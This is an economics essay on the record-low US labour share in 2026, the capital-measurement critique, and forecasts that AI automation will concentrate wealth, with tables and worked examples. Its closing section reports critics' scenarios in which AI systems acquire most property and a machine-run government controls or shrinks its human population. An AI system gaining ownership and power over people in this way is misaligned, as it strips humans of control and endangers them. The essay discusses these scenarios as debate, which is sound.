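Labour's share in the United States is at a record low on two official measures. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 52.8 per cent of output in businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That series begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The share had stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century.

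A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. It fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which the share is below half. This measure includes income from housing, which needs very little labour. The business measure excludes the rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves, so that rent cannot explain the business measure's record low.

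Labour's share in the business sector probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent. Labour's share is this cost divided by the price of output, so the share fell unless prices dropped at least as fast.

These figures do not show that AI caused the decline, most of which came before companies used generative AI widely. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He warned that the share could fall further if a few AI companies captured most of the gains. The econjared blog post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* instead stresses workers' bargaining power, the political power of capital,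 the tax code and financial markets.

The direct effect of replacing AI hardware on labour's share must be small. American investment in AI data centres and equipment was about 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026. Because the stock is growing, yearly depreciation should be lower than that, so it should have reduced labour's gross share by less than one percentage point.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a lower labour share would usually be good for workers. Using data for 12 countries, including the United States, they estimate that average wages would rise in every one if automation lowered labour's share. For the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share goes with a 2.4 per cent rise in wages, and they attribute 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They add that the result would reverse if monopoly profits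 caused the fall.

Their estimates depend on a single K and, more seriously, on the unit it is measured in. Their σ for the United States is 0.92, close to the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the wage is proportional to λ × k^(1−λ), where λ is labour's share and k is capital per hour worked. Suppose k is $150 and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.5. With k in dollars, as they measure it, the formula gives a 38 per cent rise in wages. With k in thousands of dollars, or 0.15, it gives a 31 per cent fall. A change of unit cannot affect what workers earn, so this method cannot establish whether a lower labour share raises wages. Their American data also end in 2019, before the recent spread of AI.

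The following table sorts the main claims about labour's share by what they require:

| What the claim requires | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single K | Labour's share will fall to a particular figure if capital per worker rises tenfold | The calculation raises K/L to a power |
| A single K | Capital's share will stop at a level such as 70 per cent | The demand curve for capital needs one quantity and one return |
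| A single K | A lower labour share would raise American wages by a particular amount | The estimate also depends on the unit in which K is measured |
| Cheap substitutes for labour | Workers cannot earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work | Employers would buy the machine |
| Cheap substitutes for labour | Labour's share falls when machines barely cheaper than people take over their tasks | The machines receive nearly all the income that workers lose |
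| Cheap substitutes for labour, including robots made without people | Labour's share tends to zero | It also requires patient savers, no lasting shift of spending to human services and no scarce input that halts growth |
| Evidence not yet available | AI will lower labour's share over the next decade | It depends on whether AI takes over new tasks faster than it makes automated ones cheaper |
| Evidence not yet available | The lost income will go to owners of machines | Landowners, energy companies and firms with monopoly power could receive it instead |
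| Evidence not yet available | AI caused the record low of 2026 | The decline began long before, and official accounts do not separate AI from other capital |

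## How forecasts of wealth concentration hold up

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, a family's income will depend almost entirely on what it owns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published by Trammell and Patel in December 2025, forecasts that nearly everything would then end up belonging to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, unless governments taxed capital heavily and progressively. Much of the argument compares one fortune with another, which doesn't require adding up different machines into a total. But it also depends on the rate of return and the market value of people's assets, and the capital critique applies to both.

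### From Piketty's theory to Trammell and Patel's forecast

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated until wars, redistribution or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better managers. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn more on each dollar.

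Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, saving by the rich lowers the return on everyone's capital and raises wages, which limits the growth of inequality. They expect full automation to remove this limit.

The forecasts measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth, so the Gini for income would rise to 0.75.

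Wealth concentration would probably rise further, because rich and poor own different things. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house is no use for making chips or robots. Company shares should earn much more. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. These figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 if everyone within each group owns the same amount. This is a lower bound, because averaging within groups can only reduce the coefficient, although Trammell and Patel say it is not. They expect the ownership of start-ups to be even more concentrated.

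If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95. The highest recorded Gini for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But Trammell and Patel expect people's saving rates and returns to keep differing. Some of the best investments are in private companies, which only large investors can buy into. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, mainly because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose assets are largely secret technology. If accumulating capital no longer lowers returns, the gaps between fortunes can widen indefinitely.

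### Which steps need a single capital stock

| Step in the argument | What it depends on | Does it need a single K? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all income goes to owners of capital | Cheap machine substitutes for labour | No, under the conditions in the previous section |
| The return stays high as machines accumulate | Total capital no longer has a falling marginal product | Yes, except under full automation with a fixed technique and no scarce inputs |
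| Income becomes as unequal as wealth | Everyone earns the same return | No, but it needs the future value of each person's assets |
| Shareholders gain more than homeowners | What each group owns | No |
| People who save more pull away | Differences in saving, multiplied by the return | No, but the speed depends on the return |
| People who earn more on their wealth pull away | Differences in returns | No |

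Suppose one family earns 10 per cent a year on its wealth, another earns 8 per cent, and both reinvest everything. Over 50 years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's rises by a factor of (1.10/1.08)^50, or about 2.5, whatever kind of capital they own.

The returns in this calculation are compound returns, which can be much lower than average ones. An investment that gains 40 per cent one year and loses 20 per cent the next has an average return of 10 per cent, but it compounds at only 5.8 per cent a year. Its owner would fall behind a family that earned a steady 8 per cent. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the largest fortunes to go to people who also judge risk well, taking enough risk to grow their wealth but not so much that they go bust.

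The effect of differences in saving depends more on the economic forecast. A family's wealth grows at the rate of return it earns multiplied by the fraction of that return it reinvests. Suppose two families earn the same return, but one reinvests 80 per cent of it and the other 40 per cent. Over 50 years, the ratio of their fortunes rises 2.6-fold if the annual return is 5 per cent and about 160-fold if it is 30 per cent. An economist can show without using K that the thriftier family's relative wealth grows, but needs a forecast of the return to say how fast. Most growth models derive that return from the marginal product of K.

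Piketty also linked concentration to the gap between the rate of return and the economy's growth rate. Under full automation, this gap is a poor indicator of concentration. Growth is then the saved part of the return, so the return exceeds growth whenever owners consume anything. If everyone earns the same return, a fortune grows relative to the economy only if its owner saves a larger share of that return than average.

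### Wealth that is not productive capital

Wealth is what people's assets would sell for, including assets that aren't backed by equipment. Suppose the government gives someone a permanent monopoly that brings in $10 a year. If investors require a return of 5 per cent, the monopoly sells for $10/0.05, or $200, which adds $200 to wealth without adding to the country's equipment. If investors require 10 per cent, it sells for only $100, even though the equipment and the owner's income are unchanged.

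If AI raises the return on new investment, existing claims can therefore lose value even as they pay more. For example, if the monopoly's income rises to $15 while the required return rises from 5 to 10 per cent, its price falls from $200 to $150. Trammell and Patel mention in passing that share prices may fall while dividends rise, but they don't apply this to their own figures.

A change in the rate of return affects the wealth Gini of 0.75, because economists calculate it at today's prices. Suppose the monopoly's owner has a neighbour with $100 in the bank. At a return of 5 per cent, the owner has 67 per cent of their combined wealth. If the return rises to 10 per cent and her income rises to $15, she has 60 per cent of their combined wealth and 60 per cent of their combined income of $25. A forecast based on today's wealth figures would have put her share of wealth at 67 per cent. Robinson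 objected that economists cannot measure the capital stock, K, until they know the rate of profit. They also need that rate to work out how unequal wealth will be in an automated economy.

Competition keeps a machine's price close to the cost of making a new one, so a higher return mostly changes the prices of things that nobody can reproduce, such as land and monopoly rights.

Some models rule out such revaluation by assumption. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, sets the price of installed capital at one, so household wealth always equals the stock of productive capital. Firms that automate also earn economic rents, which households receive in proportion to the capital they own. Suppose households own $200 of machines that earn 5 per cent, and the rents are $5 a year. In this model, wealth is $200 and the return is 7.5 per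 cent. A stock market would price the rents separately, at $100, so wealth would be $300 and the return 5 per cent.

Total income is $15 either way, but different people receive it. In Bayraktar's model, anyone who saves and buys a machine also gets part of the rents. With a stock market, the rents go to whoever owned the companies when investors first expected them, and later savers pay a share price that already includes them. A model without share prices therefore leaves out one of the main ways AI could make a few people very rich.

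Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided an example when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Associated Press report *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) says that price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had earlier planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. The increase from $78 to $83 added about $90 billion to the company's value, more than the $81 billion the sale raised, although it gave the company no additional chips. Shareholders' wealth grew again when trading began, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

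Anthropic was unprofitable under standard accounting rules, so its price depended on the profits investors expected and the rate at which they discounted them. Some of those profits would be a return on trained models and know-how, which are capital even though official statistics record them badly. The rest would be economic rent. Anthropic received about $79 billion from the sale, some 5 per cent of its valuation. That money can pay for new productive capital, and Ortutay reports that the company has already committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure.

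The sale both supports and contradicts Trammell and Patel's point about private companies. The public could buy only about 5 per cent of Anthropic, and only after earlier investors had collected the gains up to $1.5 trillion. But Trammell and Patel expect companies to lose interest in going public as wealth concentrates, and so far the opposite has happened. The two largest share offerings on record, by Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, both took place in 2026.

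### How automation can raise the return to wealth

In many growth models, savers will supply any amount of capital at one fixed return, so automation cannot raise the return in the long run. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019), in *Uneven Growth*, instead assume that people start adult life without assets, save as they age, and leave nothing when they die. Such savers supply more capital only at a higher return, so when automation increases demand for capital, the return rises permanently and fortunes grow faster during each lifetime. Because part of the productivity gain goes to owners of capital, wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run.

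Their main result on inequality doesn't require a quantity of capital. Consider people who all earn the same wage, w. Each person's income starts at w and grows at a rate g as they save, and a fraction p of people die each year. The fraction of people with an income above x is then:

(x/w)^(−p/g)

This is a Pareto distribution, and its average is w/(1 − g/p). Labour's share of income is the wage divided by average income, or 1 − g/p. Capital's share, after replacing worn-out equipment, must therefore be g/p, the same number that determines how unequal incomes are at the top. If c is capital's net share, the richest fraction q of people receive a share of income equal to:

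q^(1−c)

The richest 1 per cent receive 3 per cent of income if c is 25 per cent, 10 per cent if c is 50 per cent, and 32 per cent if c is 75 per cent. Real incomes are more unequal than this because wages and returns differ between people, and the formula leaves both out.

Inequality has a limit in this model only because fortunes vanish at death. Trammell and Patel expect trusts that restrict heirs' spending, and possibly much longer lives, to weaken this limit. If p falls towards zero while fortunes keep growing at the same rate, the distribution of wealth never stabilises.

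Moll and colleagues also apply the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. They assume that this automation caused the whole fall in labour's share of income. On that assumption, the model accounts for about 60 per cent of the changes in relative wages and part of the rise in top incomes. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, find that AI could instead narrow wage gaps by displacing high earners. But high earners are better placed to benefit from higher returns on capital, so wealth inequality could rise even as wage inequality falls.

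### A simulation in which a foreign owner buys the country

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulates 2,000 households with different returns on wealth, where the differences tend to persist from year to year. The Gini for wealth settles at 0.44 when the standard deviation of returns is 3 percentage points, 0.63 when it is 5 points, and 0.75 when it is 7. When Wossnig varies eight parameters together, the spread of returns has the largest effect on wealth inequality, while the elasticity of substitution, σ, explains nearly all the variation in the government's finances. This fits the distinction drawn above between differences in returns and the aggregate production function, although the simulation is designed to generate inequality from differences in returns.

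In the model, a country that uses AI owned abroad, such as Britain, pays the foreign owner a licence fee of about 13 per cent of output every year. If the government does not tax the fee, the owner ends up with about 70 per cent of the country's capital stock. In versions where AI companies take over a growing part of the economy, the owner's share is 95 to 99 per cent.

Wossnig names the Cambridge objection that aggregate capital is not always a coherent quantity, and calls task models "the modern repair". But the task models described earlier still add different machines into one K, so they do not solve this problem. Wossnig also acknowledges a simpler cause of the foreign takeover, which is that the simulated country does not trade goods. The foreign owner cannot spend the fee on British cars or whisky to ship home, so it has to buy British assets.

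Suppose output is 100 a year, the capital stock is worth 300, and the fee is 13. An owner who can only buy assets acquires over 4 per cent of the capital stock every year, while one who spends the whole fee on goods acquires none. In the simulation, final foreign ownership falls from 70 per cent to zero as the share of the fee that owners spend on goods rises from zero to 100 per cent. Output also falls, to between 70 and 75 per cent of its level without trade, because less of it goes into new capital. Wossnig's central assumption is that owners spend half, so the 70 per cent figure is an extreme case. The true figure depends on what foreign owners do with their money, which cannot be derived from any theory of capital.

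The simulation also values companies at the cost of their equipment, which leaves out their future licence fees. In a separate calculation, Wossnig prices these fees at 2.2 years of output, which raises the foreign share of the country's wealth from 69 to 75 per cent. That price implies a discount rate of about 6 per cent. At 12 per cent, the fees would be worth 1.1 years of output.

### Ownership, competition and obsolescence

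Capital income need not be unequal if ownership is widely spread. Suppose all income comes from capital and a public fund owns a fraction f of it, paying the same dividend to everyone. This multiplies the Gini coefficient for income by 1 − f. A fund that owned half of all capital would reduce a Gini of 0.95 to 0.48, while one that owned a tenth would reduce it only to 0.86. Existing share ownership is far too narrow to have this effect, since 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

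Competition could also pass the gains from AI to its buyers. Trammell and Patel concede that the developers of a new technology usually capture little of its value. Railways, for instance, mostly benefited the people who shipped goods on them. If rival AI companies drive prices down to cost, they will not earn the profits that valuations like Anthropic's depend on. In Wossnig's simulation, enough competition eliminates the licence fee and reduces foreign ownership from 69 per cent to about zero.

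Competition removes only economic rent. Machines still earn a return in a competitive market, and people who save more of that return still grow richer relative to others. How much this matters depends on how far capital accumulation lowers the return. Wossnig assumes that capital and labour are gross complements within each type of work, and in Wossnig's simulation the competitive return falls to about zero, leaving rent as the only lasting surplus. Trammell and Patel assume that capital and labour become gross substitutes, so the return stays high even without monopoly. Competition policy would therefore prevent most of the concentration in Wossnig's model but little of it in Trammell and Patel's.

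Rapid obsolescence is a weaker objection, because the returns that determine whose wealth grows fastest are net of depreciation. AI processors lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, so a fortune held in them soon disappears unless its owner keeps buying new ones. But money invested in processors that earn 40 per cent a year and lose 30 per cent grows as fast as money invested in buildings that earn 12 per cent and lose 2 per cent.

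Obsolescence endangers fortunes that depend on a single product. In the past, new companies overtook old ones and made their founders rich, which moved wealth from one family to another. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems found the new companies, because the profits will go to whoever already owns the AI.

### Taxes on capital

Trammell and Patel propose a highly progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, with especially high rates on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. The tax has to be progressive to stop the rich from growing richer relative to everyone else. In the example of the two families, taxing both at the same percentage of their wealth would not affect the ratio between their fortunes. A yearly wealth tax of 1.8 per cent on only the family that earns 10 per cent would stop that ratio from growing.

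Such a tax would probably slow growth more than it does today. In the AK model, where saving drives growth, anything that discourages saving slows growth permanently. The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead, since what people consume matters more than what they own. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But ownership would still become concentrated, along with the political power that comes with it.

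Owners can also move their capital abroad, which is easier when the capital needs no workers. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, the first raises its tax on capital, and investors make all new investments in the second. If capital earns a return of 5 per cent, all of it reinvested, the second country has twice as much capital as the first after about eight years. If the return is 100 per cent, this takes about six months. A tax on land and other natural resources avoids this problem, but these resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, which limits what governments could raise until resources become much scarcer.

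Wossnig's simulation gives a more optimistic result for taxing wealth. A yearly tax of 2 per cent reduces the Gini for wealth from 0.63 to 0.15, and even at 5 per cent households move only 7.6 per cent of their wealth abroad. But the simulated government receives shares at book value without affecting their price, and Wossnig treats the reduction in the Gini as an upper bound. The 7.6 per cent figure is based on how people respond to taxes now, when most capital still needs local workers. A wealth tax on residents also doesn't cover the foreign owner of the AI, whom the government can tax only through AI revenue or the licence fee.

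### Whether owners would keep their property

Other critics accept the arithmetic but reject the assumptions behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a blog post replying to Trammell and Patel, agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several premises that they leave unstated. These include that people remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it, and that governments protect private property however large the fortunes become. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems are allowed to own property, the best investors among them will end up with most of it, and that barring them from ownership will make it hard for them to do business.

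The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar objection in a comment on the original essay. He argues that new technology creates new kinds of assets, and that AI systems will predict better than people which of these will become valuable, so the human share of capital could fall to roughly zero. The rich who bought shares before the transition would then lose out along with everyone else.

Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows if growth comes from capital. They also argue that people could keep political power after their work loses its value, because small groups will still be able to do enough damage to demand a say. Kulveit replies that biological weapons pose little threat to a government run by machines, and that such a government would have reason to control or shrink a population able to threaten it. Kulveit's argument seems stronger, because the power to do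 harm is a poor basis for lasting rights, and Trammell and Patel offer little else to explain why a state that no longer needs its citizens would protect them.

Trammell and Patel's forecast requires property rights to stay secure for generations while almost everyone owns almost nothing. That assumption is safer over a decade or two, when courts and tax offices might work much as they do now, than over the centuries that a Gini close to 1 might require. A reader of Mowshowitz's post also points out that property rights have rarely survived for long once much of the population had no stake in them. Mowshowitz expects that voters will redistribute extreme fortunes if democracy lasts, and that whoever holds power will decide who owns what if it does not.
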